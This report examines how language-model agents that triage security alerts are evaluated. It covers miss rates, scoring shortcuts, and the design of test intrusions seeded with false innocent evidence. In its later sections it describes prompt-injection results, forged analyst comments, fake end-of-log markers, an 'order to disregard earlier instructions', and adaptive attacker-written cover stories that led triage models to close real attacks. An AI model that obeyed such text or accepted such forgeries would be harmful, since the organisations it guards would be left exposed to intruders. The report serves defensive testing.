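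The other tasks ask the model to find particular stages of an intrusion, and models missed these much more often. For example, the DARPA scenarios contain 19 instances of lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash found seven, the most of any model tested, and GPT-5 found one.

### Scoring well without investigating

A benchmark with accurate labels can still reward an agent that does not investigate. This is easy to check for ALERT-BENCH because Tsegai and colleagues publish its composition.

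| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server returned a "400" error (rule 31101) | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated "400" errors from one source (rule 31151) | 33 | 0 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| Generic intrusion detection event | 0 | 275 |
| Virus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

The first two rules account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and for no benign ones. Suppose a filter escalates every alert from these two rules and closes everything else. It catches 220 attack alerts, misses five and raises no false alarms:

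F score (β = 1) = 2 × 220 ÷ (2 × 220 + 5 + 0) = 0.989

The filter's false-negative rate is 2.2% and its investigation load is 17.6%. These figures are calculated from the table; Tsegai and colleagues do not report them. The filter runs no searches, yet it outperforms both the best of their five designs, which scored 0.744, and AIDA, the system they propose as an improvement, which scored 0.958 with a false-negative rate of 3.1%.

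The five designs evidently did not use this shortcut, or they would have missed far fewer attacks. Writing the filter requires knowing the labels, which the models did not have. The high miss rates are therefore still evidence of a problem, especially since the detection rule's name was enough to identify nearly every alert the designs missed.

A high score on this sample is harder to interpret because an agent could reach it either by investigating well or by treating web errors as signs of an attack. A developer who adjusts prompts on similar alerts could build in the second habit without meaning to. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's prompts on 170 other alerts from the same recording, and the prompts include advice that, for scans, the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. That advice is sensible, but it also happens to fit 220 of the 225 attack alerts. They later tried AIDA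 on a second recording, where it missed one of about 20 attack alerts, but they did not run the other five designs there or publish a full breakdown by rule.

The sample also contains very few attacks that resemble harmless activity. In most companies, faulty software and badly formed links produce "400" errors just as scans do, so an analyst has to tell them apart. An agent in ALERT-BENCH never sees an innocent "400" error. At most five attack alerts require it to distinguish between two alerts from the same rule, too few to measure how well it does this.

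The misses may also mean that the model recognised the scan and judged it unimportant. Many SOCs see constant scanning from the internet and wouldn't want an analyst to look at each failed request. The labels count closing such an alert as a missed attack, which is right for this recording because the scan was part of an intrusion that went further.

AuditBench has a different weakness in its scoring. A model gets credit for an attack scenario if it flags any piece of the logs as highly suspicious, while each flagged piece of a benign scenario counts as a separate false alarm. The two Gemini models caught all ten attacks, but they also flagged about 80% of the benign pieces. A program that flagged 80% of all pieces at random would miss only about 0.2 of the ten attacks on average, because most attack scenarios have several pieces and it needs to flag just one. The Gemini models' perfect detection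 is therefore almost no evidence that they can tell attacks from benign activity. GPT-5's perfect detection is better evidence because it flagged only 9% of the benign pieces.

Something similar may explain part of the SIR-Bench result. In cases where malicious software ran on a server, Amazon's agent detected 96.3% of attacks but found only 18.0% of the facts it should have discovered by searching. It also escalated more than half of the harmless cases of this type. CloudTrail doesn't record what happens inside a server, so the agent often had little evidence, and it seems to have escalated when in doubt. A SOC would want that, but the 96.3% then reflects the agent's caution more than its ability to investigate.

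### When the agent can act, or only has to answer

An agent that can shut down machines may have the opposite problem. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a simulation in which an attack continues while the agent investigates. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reads data and tries to send it out. The agent has 15 steps in which it can query logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a web domain, reset a user's account, or submit a report. Each scenario has a fixed answer, and Barnes scores the agent's actions, regardless of what it writes in the report.

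Barnes ran four models on 40 episodes each.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

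When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also isolated or blocked something harmless, which could take down a working service in a company. The last two columns are the most relevant to premature conclusions. Claude waited more than twice as long as GPT-5.2 before acting but had checked trusted evidence about its target barely more often, so a long investigation can still omit this check.

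These results don't show that models are generally too quick to see attacks. Every OpenSec episode contains an attack, so an agent is never wrong to suspect one, and the prompt lists each containment tool with a usage example. The scoring also has no penalty for letting the attack continue. Claude took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. These are OpenSec's closest equivalent to missed attacks, although Claude may have described the attack correctly in its report.

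Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, built *ExCyTIn-Bench* by staging eight attacks on a fictional company and collecting 57 tables of logs from Microsoft's own security products. The agent queries this database to answer questions such as which account or address was involved in a later step of the attack. A language model wrote the questions from a graph linking alerts to the accounts, machines and files they mention, so each question has a definite answer. An agent gets partial credit for finding a step on the way to that answer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the models tested, at 0.606 out of 1. Each question assumes that an attack took place, so the score doesn't show whether a model would have closed the case.

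Elastic, which sells a SIEM, tests models inside its own product. It seeds one intrusion, gives every model the same 21 requests, and removes the models' names before grading. The grader sees every search and tool call as well as the answer. Even a correct answer can earn at most 6 points out of 10 if the model skipped a required tool call. This rule is useful for catching unsupported verdicts. But Elastic has an interest in showing that its product works, and a test with a single real intrusion cannot give a false-negative rate for a queue that mixes malicious and benign alerts.

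### Why the miss rates differ so much

The table below compares the five tests that ask for a verdict on both attacks and harmless activity.

| Test | How the agent gets evidence | Share of attacks | Attacks missed | Benign items treated as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, five designs | Searches a SIEM | 18% of alerts | 40–70% | 0.1–7% |
| SIR-Bench, Amazon's agent | Searches cloud records | 60% of cases | 3% | 27–31% |
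| Oslo study, with searches | Mostly ready-made queries | Half of runs | 0–4% | 0–1%, plus 10–100% "uncertain" |
| SIABench, four models | Receives a traffic recording | 41% of alerts | 2–15% | 0–43% |
| AuditBench triage, five models | Receives the logs in pieces | 40% of scenarios | 0–30% | 7–81% of pieces |

Having to search probably explains a large part of the gap. In the Oslo study, the same four models closed the attack far less often once they had the results of directed searches. In ALERT-BENCH, the agents were much more likely to close an attack alert when their searches had found nothing. This problem doesn't arise in SIABench because the evidence is always in the file. But SIR-Bench also requires searching and has a low miss rate, so searching can't be the whole explanation.

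Another part is how readily each agent escalates. GPT-4.1 in ALERT-BENCH raised almost no false alarms but missed many attacks, while Amazon's agent missed few attacks but escalated more than a quarter of the harmless cases. An agent can miss fewer attacks by escalating more often, without investigating any better. How readily it escalates depends on the developers' instructions, and may also depend on the mix of cases they use to tune those instructions. If 60% of the development cases are attacks, an agent that escalates by default will look good.

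The share of attacks could also change what a model does. An agent that searches the ALERT-BENCH logs sees mostly routine activity around each alert, which might make the alert look routine too. None of these studies varied only the share of attacks, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Results also depend on which answers a benchmark allows. GPT-5-mini often fell back on "uncertain" in the Oslo study. ALERT-BENCH doesn't allow that answer, so the model would have had to choose another, and nobody knows which. AuditBench lets a model rate activity as low, medium or high in suspicion, but only "high" counts as detection. A model that rates a real attack "medium" counts as having missed it, even though a cautious SOC would have had someone check the activity.

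The task can matter more than all of this. GPT-5 missed none of the ten attacks in AuditBench's triage task but missed 18 of the 19 lateral movements in the DARPA logs. Deciding that something is wrong in a set of logs is much easier than identifying the records that show it.

Finally, some of the models are old. GPT-4.1 scored 0.338 on ExCyTIn-Bench, against 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5, so a newer model might well do better on ALERT-BENCH than GPT-4.1 did. Nobody has published a run of a newer model with the five designs. The named models in the main comparisons above all date from 2025 or earlier, so there is little evidence about the models a SOC would buy at the end of 2026.

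The best available evidence on a newer model is still Canale's simulation, in which Gemini 4 closed 36% of attack alerts. It was a different test with few attacks, so it can't show how much models have improved since GPT-4.1, but it does show that a newer model can also have a high miss rate.

### Which benchmarks contain planted benign evidence?

Planted benign evidence is a record that testers add to an attack to suggest an innocent explanation, such as a change ticket that seems to explain a data theft. The record contains no instructions to the model. None of the benchmarks described here reports using such evidence.

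ALERT-BENCH and the Oslo study use unmodified recordings of attacks. Jajodia and colleagues describe no additions to the traffic in SIABench, and Anand and colleagues state that AuditBench does not test attacks designed to evade language models. ExCyTIn-Bench surrounds its attacks with simulated everyday activity, but this activity is random and doesn't explain the attack. In one of Elastic's requests, the user complains of "noise" and asks whether it is a real threat or a false positive. That wording could nudge a model towards closing the case, but it is in the user's question, not the logs.

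OpenSec does contain deliberately misleading material in the form of prompt injections, which are instructions to the agent placed in the benchmark's emails and logs. The most effective kind imitated the language of security work and led to a violation in 15–25% of cases, depending on the model. This measures whether an agent obeys an attacker's instructions, but an agent that ignored all of them could still believe a false maintenance record.

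SIR-Bench comes closest to what is needed. Its harmless cases look suspicious at first but contain clear evidence of an innocent purpose, which the agent has to find. Begimher and colleagues made some of the attack cases from false alarms by replaying real attack steps in the original setting. Those cases may still contain traces of the innocent explanation, but the researchers don't say that they kept any, and they don't report results for those cases separately. They leave tests against deliberate manipulation to future work. From their description, only the harmless cases are meant to contain a convincing innocent explanation, so an agent that closed a case as soon as it found one would nearly always be right.

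## How is a test intrusion given innocent-looking evidence?

A tester runs an attack in a test environment and adds records that make it look like ordinary work. The result shows what a model investigator does when there is a plausible but false innocent explanation. The evidence must allow an investigator to disprove that explanation, or the verdict will depend on luck. The explanation must also be convincing, because otherwise the model may recognise, without investigating, that a tester added the records.

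In an invented example, someone uses an administrator's account to log in to a company's payroll server at 23:40, exports the payroll database and copies it to a cloud storage address that the server has never contacted. The login form asks for a reason, and the user enters the number of an existing change ticket, which describes a move of the payroll data to new storage that night. The move is genuine in the benign version of the case, but in the attack version an intruder who controls the administrator's laptop and password has written the ticket as cover.

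Managers approve this kind of work in a separate list of the nights when staff may work on each server. Administrators can read the list but can't change it. In the benign version, the list has an entry for the payroll server tonight, while in the attack version the server's only entry is for Saturday. The alert, the session and the ticket are the same in both versions, so the approval list is the discriminating evidence, a record that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other.

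### Building the case

The tester needs an attack in which every step is known. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark in which agents examine a cloud machine after a break-in, ran ten complete attacks on real machines, chosen to resemble the incidents on 372 compromised hosts. *SIR-Bench* replayed old incidents, and Canale simulated a whole company. Real machines produce authentic logs, but a simulation is easier to rerun with one change.

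The tester should label individual events as well as whole cases. Canale does this for 26 types of attack, and also labels harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers responding to an outage, nightly backups and newly installed software. A seeded case needs two more labels, one for the planted records and one for the discriminating evidence. The tester can then see whether the model read the ticket, the approval list, both or neither before it gave a verdict. Other records, such as traces of how the intruder took over the laptop, may also separate the two versions of the payroll case. These need labels too, because a model that finds them has solved the case just as well.

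Next, the tester chooses an innocent explanation. Good candidates are the reasons earlier alerts of the same type turned out to be harmless, because an analyst would expect them and an intruder would want to imitate them.

Research on anti-forensics, the deliberate spoiling of digital evidence, offers some guidance on what intruders might falsify. *SoK: Understanding Anti-Forensics Concepts* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 papers. Falsifying or manipulating data was the most studied technique, with 42 papers, followed by hiding data (29), attacking forensic tools or methods (25), wiping traces (19) and obscuring a trail (14). Much of the work on falsification concerns timestamps. Two papers explain how to manufacture a digital alibi, which is close to what the intruder's ticket does.

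These counts show what researchers study, which may differ from what intruders do. About half of the papers concern data storage, while only three concern the cloud and four concern networks, so the review is more useful to a tester who wants to falsify a file date than to one who wants to falsify a ticket or a cloud record. The review also left out many papers on malware that evades detection, because they had no legal or investigative setting.

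The tester may plant records only where the intruder could have written them at that point in the attack. With the stolen account, the payroll intruder can write the reason for the session, the ticket, the commands and the names of files, but not the approval list, the login server's own log or the staff rota. If the tester added a false approval to the list, the intruder would also have to have taken over a manager's account, and the list would no longer distinguish the two versions of the case.

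An outsider with no account can also write some of the evidence, though less of it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, assume such an attacker, who controls fields including web addresses, attempted usernames and domain lookups. A system that logs these fields stores whatever the attacker typed in them.

A planted record also needs the details that normally accompany a real one. Barnes attached a source and a level of trust to every item of evidence in OpenSec after noticing during development that models were less likely to take containment action when these were missing or unrealistic. Barnes gives no figures, but the observation suggests that a ticket with no author, creation time or status history could change a model's behaviour regardless of its content.

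### Checking that the case can be solved

Closing an alert as benign shows a failure to investigate only if investigating would have helped. The tester therefore has to confirm that evidence distinguishing the intrusion from benign activity exists, that the agent's tools can retrieve it, and that the alert does not already contain it.

In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, along with a note claiming that the animals were triceratopses. They asked an agent whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos. The agent wrongly answered no and cited the note. The photographs would have settled the question, but the agent couldn't view them because its connection to the forensic software returned every file as text. This single run therefore can't show whether the agent would have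 checked the photographs if it had been able to.

SIR-Bench (Begimher et al.) counts a finding as new only if it is absent from the alert, gives independent evidence for or against an attack, and takes a tool call to discover. Engineers also tag each expected finding with the tool that retrieves it. A tester can apply the same three criteria to the approval list, then run the search by hand to confirm that it works.

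That search should return a record in both versions. If the attack version had no entry for the payroll server, an empty result could mean either that nobody approved the work or that the agent had misspelled the server's name. The entry for Saturday removes this ambiguity.

The evidence must also be strong enough to change a sensible verdict. Suppose approval for the night is missing in 95% of attacks like this one, and in 5% of genuine jobs because staff sometimes start early. A missing approval then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. If the odds were 1 to 20 after reading the ticket, they become about even, and few SOCs would close an alert at those odds. If half of all genuine jobs lacked approval, the odds would rise only to about 1 to 11, and an agent could read the list, weigh it correctly and still have a reasonable argument for closing the alert.

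Experienced analysts should then try to solve the case without knowing which version they have, using the same tools as the agent. Each analyst should see only one version, since comparing the two would reveal what the tester changed. If the analysts can't tell an attack from genuine maintenance, the case is too hard to count against a model. If they can tell without opening the approval list, the tester has overlooked a clue.

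Begimher and colleagues used a lighter check, in which one security engineer labelled each case and another reviewed it. The two disagreed on about 8% of cases. A reviewer who starts from a colleague's answer may accept it too easily, so blind solutions are better evidence that a case is fair. Agreement on the verdict was 94.2%, but the engineers' lists of findings that required investigation overlapped by only 81.3% on average. Experts can evidently agree that something is an attack but differ over which records an investigator should find, which is a reason to accept more than one route to the right answer.

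The last check is for accidental giveaways. A tester who writes all the false tickets in one afternoon may give them consecutive numbers, leave the same field blank or set their times to the exact minute. A model could use such patterns to recognise the seeded attacks, and would then appear to have worked out that the explanation was false.

Canale looked for such patterns with simple statistical models, each using only one kind of information to separate attack events from normal events. Canale measured each model by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen attack event higher than a randomly chosen normal event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

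| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Event and session identifiers | 0.50 |
| Which fields are present | 0.61 |
| Timing | 0.63 |
| Content of the fields | 0.72 |

The identifiers did not reveal whether a case was an intrusion or benign, and the fields and timing revealed it slightly. The content should differ somewhat between the two, because an investigator has to use it to tell them apart. For seeded cases, the audit would have to compare false tickets with genuine ones, since a false ticket that resembles ordinary events could still differ from the genuine tickets in the benign versions.

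A second way to look for leaks is to run the agent with its search tools switched off. The alert and ticket are identical in both versions of the payroll case, so the agent should close both equally often. If it closes the genuine version more often, something in the material is revealing the answer.

### Four versions of each case

Testing only an attack with an innocent-looking record planted in the evidence can't show whether the record caused a wrongful closure, because the model might have closed the alert anyway. It also can't show whether a model that escalated the attack had checked the record or escalates everything. Answering both questions requires an attack and a benign version of the case, each tested with and without the record.

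| | No ticket | Ticket cited |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Shows how often the model misses the attack unaided | Shows how often it misses the attack when a false explanation is available |
| Benign | Shows how often it closes harmless work that has no obvious explanation | Shows how often it closes harmless work when the explanation is true |

The bottom right version is the matched benign case. In the two versions without a ticket, the reason field is blank and the ticketing system has no ticket for the job. An agent can still solve these two versions because the approval list is unchanged.

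The table illustrates these comparisons with invented closing rates for four investigators that differ only in how they treat tickets.

| Investigator | Attack, no ticket | Attack, false ticket | Benign, no ticket | Benign, genuine ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any ticket | 10% | 70% | 40% | 75% |
| Ignores tickets | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Escalates whenever it sees a ticket | 10% | 2% | 40% | 5% |
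| Checks tickets against the approval list | 10% | 12% | 40% | 90% |

In the attack row, the false ticket raises the first investigator's wrongful closure rate by 60 percentage points and barely changes the others' rates. If the test included only attacks, the third investigator would rank best, since it misses only 2% of the seeded attacks. The benign versions show that it achieves this by sending nearly all properly documented maintenance to an analyst.

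The most informative comparison is between the two ticket columns. Those versions differ only in the approval list, so an investigator can close them at different rates only by using that list or some other labelled record that differs. The first investigator closes the genuine case 5 points more often than the attack, and the fourth closes it 78 points more often. Without a ticket, the gap is 30 points for all four. With the ticket, the first investigator is therefore worse at telling attacks from harmless work, even though it decides correctly on harmless work more often.

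For this to work, the versions must be identical except for the intended change. Canale's simulator makes this possible by drawing any added events from a separate stream of random numbers, so a simulated world with an addition contains exactly the original events plus the new ones. In a simulator with a single stream, adding one ticket could change every login and backup that follows.

Benign cases from elsewhere in the logs are a poor substitute. Eilertsen and colleagues took their benign cases from the same web server as the attack, but from a different period, and assumed that everything in that period was harmless. The machine is the same, but the traffic and the time both differ. A model could tell benign cases from the attack by which period is busier, without weighing any explanation of the evidence.

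The published design closest to the two-by-two comes from software auditing. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one after programmers had fixed it. Some functions came with notes from a code-analysis program. The researchers could fabricate an assurance that a flawed function had the missing safety check, or an alarm that a fixed function lacked the newly added one. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so that the presence of a note alone could not explain the result.

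False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because a model that read that a check was missing looked for the check and found it. In a follow-up on seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by an average of 16 percentage points more than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

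This resembles what Bono found in human analysts, who deferred mainly to false verdicts that an email was safe. It also suggests that planted benign evidence would work on model investigators, since reassuring records seem to get less scrutiny than alarming ones. But the models in Liu and Gao's study had the code in front of them and could have refuted every false note by reading it. A SOC investigator has to retrieve the contradicting evidence, which might make false reassurance more effective, though their study can't show that.

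Two details of their design apply here. They included true notes about unrelated operations, and the equivalent here would be a ticket for some other server. If that also raises the closing rate, the model is reacting to the presence of a ticket and not to the explanation in it. They also noticed that when a model already flags almost every function, an alarm can make it flag only a few more. In the same way, a false ticket can't have much effect on an agent that already closes 95% of the attacks without one, so the test should use an attack that the agent usually catches when there is no false ticket.

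The design artificially makes tickets equally common in attacks and harmless cases, so a ticket doesn't help distinguish them. In a real SOC, tickets probably accompany maintenance far more often than attacks, and a model is right to become less suspicious when it finds one. The rate of wrongful closure in seeded cases therefore measures how a model behaves when an intruder has prepared a cover story, not how many attacks it would miss in a typical week. If 5% of attacks came with a false ticket and the ticket raised the miss rate from 10% to 70%, the overall miss rate would rise from 10% to 13%. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of attacks that come with a false ticket, and that share could grow once intruders know that language models are reading the logs.

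### Evidence is not an instruction

Planted benign evidence is a false claim that works if the reader believes it, whereas prompt injection relies on an embedded instruction that the reader must obey. Breitinger and colleagues base their classification of attacks on this distinction. A false claim can mislead a person as easily as a model, but only a model is likely to follow an instruction hidden in a log file.

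Injected instructions and false claims call for different defences. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a common type of detector looks for text that takes control of a model, so it misses false claims, which contain no instructions.

The boundary between a claim and an instruction is blurry in practice. A person who reads that somebody has already checked a file and found it irrelevant will treat this as a claim to verify, but a model may treat it as an instruction to skip the file. A cautious rule for test designers is that planted records should describe only who did what, when and why, and should not mention the alert, the investigation or the verdict. The note about the triceratopses breaks this rule because it also contained an instruction to disregard the rhinoceros label. The result is the same whether the agent believed the claim or followed the instruction.

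Pandey and Bhujang's study falls on this boundary. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each condition, 120 of them malicious, and added text to one attacker-controlled field of every malicious entry. GPT-4o-mini then classified each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. They ran every combination with no defence and with each of three defences: marking field contents as untrusted data, marking them and also filtering out suspicious phrases, and restricting the model to fixed answers. The table shows how often the added text succeeded in the classification and summary tasks.

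| Kind of added text | Classified as benign, no defence | Classified as benign, with a defence | Misleading summary, no defence | Misleading summary, with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to disregard earlier instructions | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0–15% |
| False claim of authority with an order | 68% | 15–33% | 49% | 24–44% |
| Context manipulation | 17% | 16–22% | 96% | 27–75% |
| Order made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

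Context manipulation is the closest of the four to planted evidence. It imitates trusted output, for example with a false end-of-log marker, a forged analyst's comment or a forged final classification. When malicious entries contained a plain instruction, the model classified none of them as benign, so it seems to have had little trouble recognising these attacks, and the forged material probably caused most of the 16–22%.

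In the summaries behind the 96% figure, the model hardly ever called the attack benign outright. Instead, it left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A SOC that searched its summaries only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases.

Even so, context manipulation includes more than an innocent explanation. A forged verdict gives the model the answer, and a false end marker confuses it about which text is log data. Unlike a change ticket, neither gives a reason the activity might be harmless. The 96% is therefore evidence that a model can mistake an attacker's text for trusted output, but weak evidence of how the same model would treat a plausible ticket.

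The design also lacks a matched benign case, because Pandey and Bhujang left the benign entries unchanged. An investigator could have scored perfectly by flagging every entry with strange text, without understanding any of the attacks. Like the auditors in Liu and Gao's study, the model had nothing to search, so the results can't show whether it would have looked for confirmation.

### Fixed text and stories that adapt

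Canale tested instruction-like text and cover stories on the triage models in the simulated company. The first experiment used fixed text, such as orders to classify the activity as benign and an imitation of a tool command. The simulator added this text to fields an attacker could write to, including command lines and the justifications for emergency access. Canale then compared each case with an otherwise identical one without the text.

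The planted text rarely led a model to close a case. When it appeared in half of the writable fields across all activity, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite encountered it in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither model closed any of them because of it. Canale then put the text in every field that an attacker could write during the attack itself. As a result, flash-lite closed one extra case but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and tended to call the altered cases malicious, so on average the text left an attacker slightly worse off.

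In the second experiment, another copy of flash-lite played the attacker. It wrote short text for the fields that an attacker legitimately controls, received only the triage model's verdict in return, and tried again if the alert stayed open. Canale left out the attacks that the triage model closed without added text.

| Triage model | Closed without added text | Attacks targeted | Closed after 1 try | After 4 tries | After 8 tries |
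|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 27 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 24 | 17% | 17% | Not tested |

Including the attacks that the models closed without any added innocent-looking evidence, flash-lite closed 34 of 46 (74%) and Gemini 4 closed 8 of 28 (29%). These figures don't include the effect of any policy limit on what the model may close. Excluding those attacks, the rates were 56% for flash-lite and 17% for Gemini 4. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 37% to 72% for flash-lite and about 7% to 36% for Gemini 4.

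The texts that succeeded were cover stories rather than instructions. They presented the activity as an authorised debugging session, a routine health check or maintenance under a ticket. The triage prompt already told the models to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction, but this does not help against a false story, which a model can treat as data and still accept. The prompt also warned that legitimate activity often looks suspicious and listed examples such as emergency access during an outage. That warning is accurate and helps reduce false alarms, but it may also have made the cover stories more convincing.

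The two experiments differ both in what the text contained and in whether the attacker could try again, so the whole gap can't be attributed to adaptation. On the first try, before the attacker had received any feedback, the stories led flash-lite to close 22% of its cases and Gemini 4 to close 17%, compared with almost none for fixed instructions. That difference probably comes from the content and from fitting each story to its attack. With feedback and further tries, flash-lite's rate rose to 56%, but Gemini 4's did not rise in three more attempts.

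Some of flash-lite's later closures may be due to chance. Canale puts the background rate of changed verdicts in the first experiment at about 10%. If every try had an independent 10% chance of closing an alert for reasons unrelated to the story, eight tries would close 57% of the cases (1 − 0.9⁸). That figure is surely too high, because some of those changes must have gone the other way, and a repeated run on unchanged alerts gave the same verdict all 169 times. But Canale describes no comparison in which the attacker adds neutral text and retries just as often, so it's hard to tell how much the stories improved over repeated tries.

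Fixed planted evidence can still understate the risk. A tester who writes one innocent explanation for each attack measures only how the model responds to that explanation. An intruder with access to the same product could try many explanations on a private copy and use only one that works. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found that fixed templates failed or backfired against automated code reviewers, while descriptions refined through repeated attempts succeeded in 32 of 33 cases. If a model rarely closes cases wrongly in tests with fixed evidence, that is therefore weak evidence that it is safe from a determined intruder.

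An adaptive test can overstate how easily a real intruder would succeed. Real intruders usually can't see a SOC's verdicts, and failed attempts can expose them. In Canale's experiment, the model called the activity malicious in more than 80% of the attacker's attempts. An intruder who made those attempts on a live system would probably have attracted attention well before the eighth attempt.

A reasonable compromise is to use an adaptive attacker to find stories, then plant the same stories unchanged when testing other models. Canale did this with 227 texts from the second experiment, replaying them against a small model fine-tuned for triage. The model closed five of 34 attacks with no added text, and 11 when the attacker could pick the best text written for each attack. The old fixed instructions had made the same model close fewer attacks than usual. Stories found this way are harder than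 those a tester would write in one sitting, and the same set can be used for every model in a comparison.

To be used in the two-by-two design, each of Canale's stories would need a harmless case in which the same story is true. The intrusion case would also need a record, accessible through the model's tools, showing that the story is false. The triage model in these experiments received a prepared file of up to 25 events with some background on the people and machines involved. Its closures were wrong, but it had no way to look up the ticket or authorisation that a story mentioned.

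## When is a closure premature and not just wrong?

To call a closure premature, a tester has to decide how much evidence is enough. One way is to mark the sufficiency point, the earliest moment when the evidence gathered is enough for the right verdict, and count any closure before it as premature.

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu et al., 2026) uses this definition to test language models on medical diagnosis. Each of its 1,050 cases comes from a published case report and has ten candidate diagnoses. The model receives one finding at a time, and after each finding it either waits or gives a diagnosis, which ends the case. The sufficiency point is the first turn at which only the correct diagnosis still fits the findings. On average, a case has 25.6 findings and reaches its sufficiency point at turn 21.3.

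The nine models diagnosed prematurely in 16% to 99% of cases, and between 10% and 47% of those diagnoses were right. For alerts, timing and correctness combine like this:

| | Closed before the sufficiency point | Closed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alert | Right but premature | Right and justified |
| Attack alert | Wrong and premature | Wrong but not premature |

If an agent closes an attack as benign after the sufficiency point, it had the evidence and misjudged it, so telling it to search longer would probably not help.

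The definition needs two changes for security work. The medical models received their findings in a fixed order, so a turn number was enough to mark the sufficiency point. A model investigator chooses its own searches, so the tester has to mark the point with a set of records instead. In both versions of the payroll case, the agent reaches that point when it has read the approval list's entries for the payroll server.

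The medical definition also requires the evidence to rule out every other explanation, which security records seldom do. A SOC can instead set its threshold for closing by deciding how many false escalations are as bad as one missed attack. In the earlier example, the odds of an attack were 1 to 20 after the agent read the payroll ticket. At the same approval rates as before, finding an approval for that night would divide those odds by 19, to 1 to 380. If one missed attack is as bad as 80 false escalations, the SOC should close only at odds below 1 to 80, so closing is premature until the agent finds the approval. If one missed attack is as bad as only nine, the ticket is enough. A rate of premature closure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ratio the SOC chose.

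Some attacks have no sufficiency point, such as the backup theft by an intruder who controls both the engineer's laptop and the supplier's account. Testers should leave these cases out of the count. In other attacks, the sufficiency point comes before the first search. If an analyst would escalate a web scan from the alert alone, an agent that closes it makes an error of judgment, however little it searched.

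### Who marks the point?

Feng and colleagues had three language models from different companies independently mark the point in each case, and kept only the cases where all three chose the same turn. A fourth model then had to confirm the turn three times. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 cases and, by majority vote, accepted 94% as accurately marked. When the reviewers placed the point themselves, their answers for a case had an average standard deviation of 0.84 turns.

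This agreement partly reflects which cases were kept. Of the 7,472 usable questions at the start of this stage, only 1,810 passed the marking and the other quality checks. Cases in which the evidence builds up gradually, as it may often do in real intrusions, are the hardest to mark, and requiring unanimity tends to remove them.

A disagreement of one or two turns matters much more for some models than for others. If a diagnosis up to two turns early counts as on time, the premature rate for Qwen3.8-27B falls from 36.6% to 21.0%. The rate for the smaller Qwen3-8B falls only from 99.1% to 96.0%, because it usually answers far more than two turns early.

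The sufficiency point, where the agent has seen enough evidence to settle the case, is easier to locate in a seeded test intrusion because the builder chose the discriminating record in advance. Annotators can still disagree about how strong that record is, or whether another record would have settled the case sooner. A sensible procedure is to list every set of records that would be enough and place the sufficiency point where the agent has first seen all the records in any one set. If annotators still differ, the tester can report two rates, one for closures that all of them call premature and one for closures that at least one does.

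### Four routes to a wrongful closure

An agent can fail to use the decisive record in four ways, and each leaves a different trace.

| Route | Example from the payroll attack | What the trace must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Never searched | The agent reads the ticket and closes without querying the approval list | Every query with its arguments |
| Searched and found nothing | It misspells the server's name and gets no entries | The response to every query, with empty results kept apart from errors |
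| Misread the record | It retrieves Saturday's entry and takes it as approval for tonight | The exact text the model received, and what it wrote about it |
| Noted the record and closed anyway | It writes that nobody approved tonight's work, then closes because the ticket looks genuine | The same, plus the final verdict |

A closure is premature if the agent has not reached the sufficiency point, either because it never searched or because it found nothing. An agent that misread or overrode the record has passed that point, so its closure is wrong but not premature.

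Coders should begin with the log of searches and results, since it shows whether the decisive record reached the model. The log has to include what the model received as well as what the SIEM returned, because some agents shorten long results before the model reads them. If the agent cut off the approval list's entry, the model never saw it. Tsegai and colleagues record the error message when a query is rejected, and an empty result when a query runs but finds no matches. Without that distinction, a mistyped query looks the same as one that found no matches.

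Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to find out what it failed to look up. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) had 32 models request test results one at a time in 20 blood cancer cases. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69), though this doesn't prove that more requests would have helped, since a better model may both request more and diagnose better. In the last of three rounds, the models obtained only 26% of the available information, and several made only one or two requests before answering, which left molecular test results unread. Yet 91% of the evaluations of their reasoning reached the threshold for high quality on a clinical reasoning scale, and the researchers found errors in only 89 of 1,008. The most common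 errors were stopping the search at the first plausible answer, premature closure, and anchoring.

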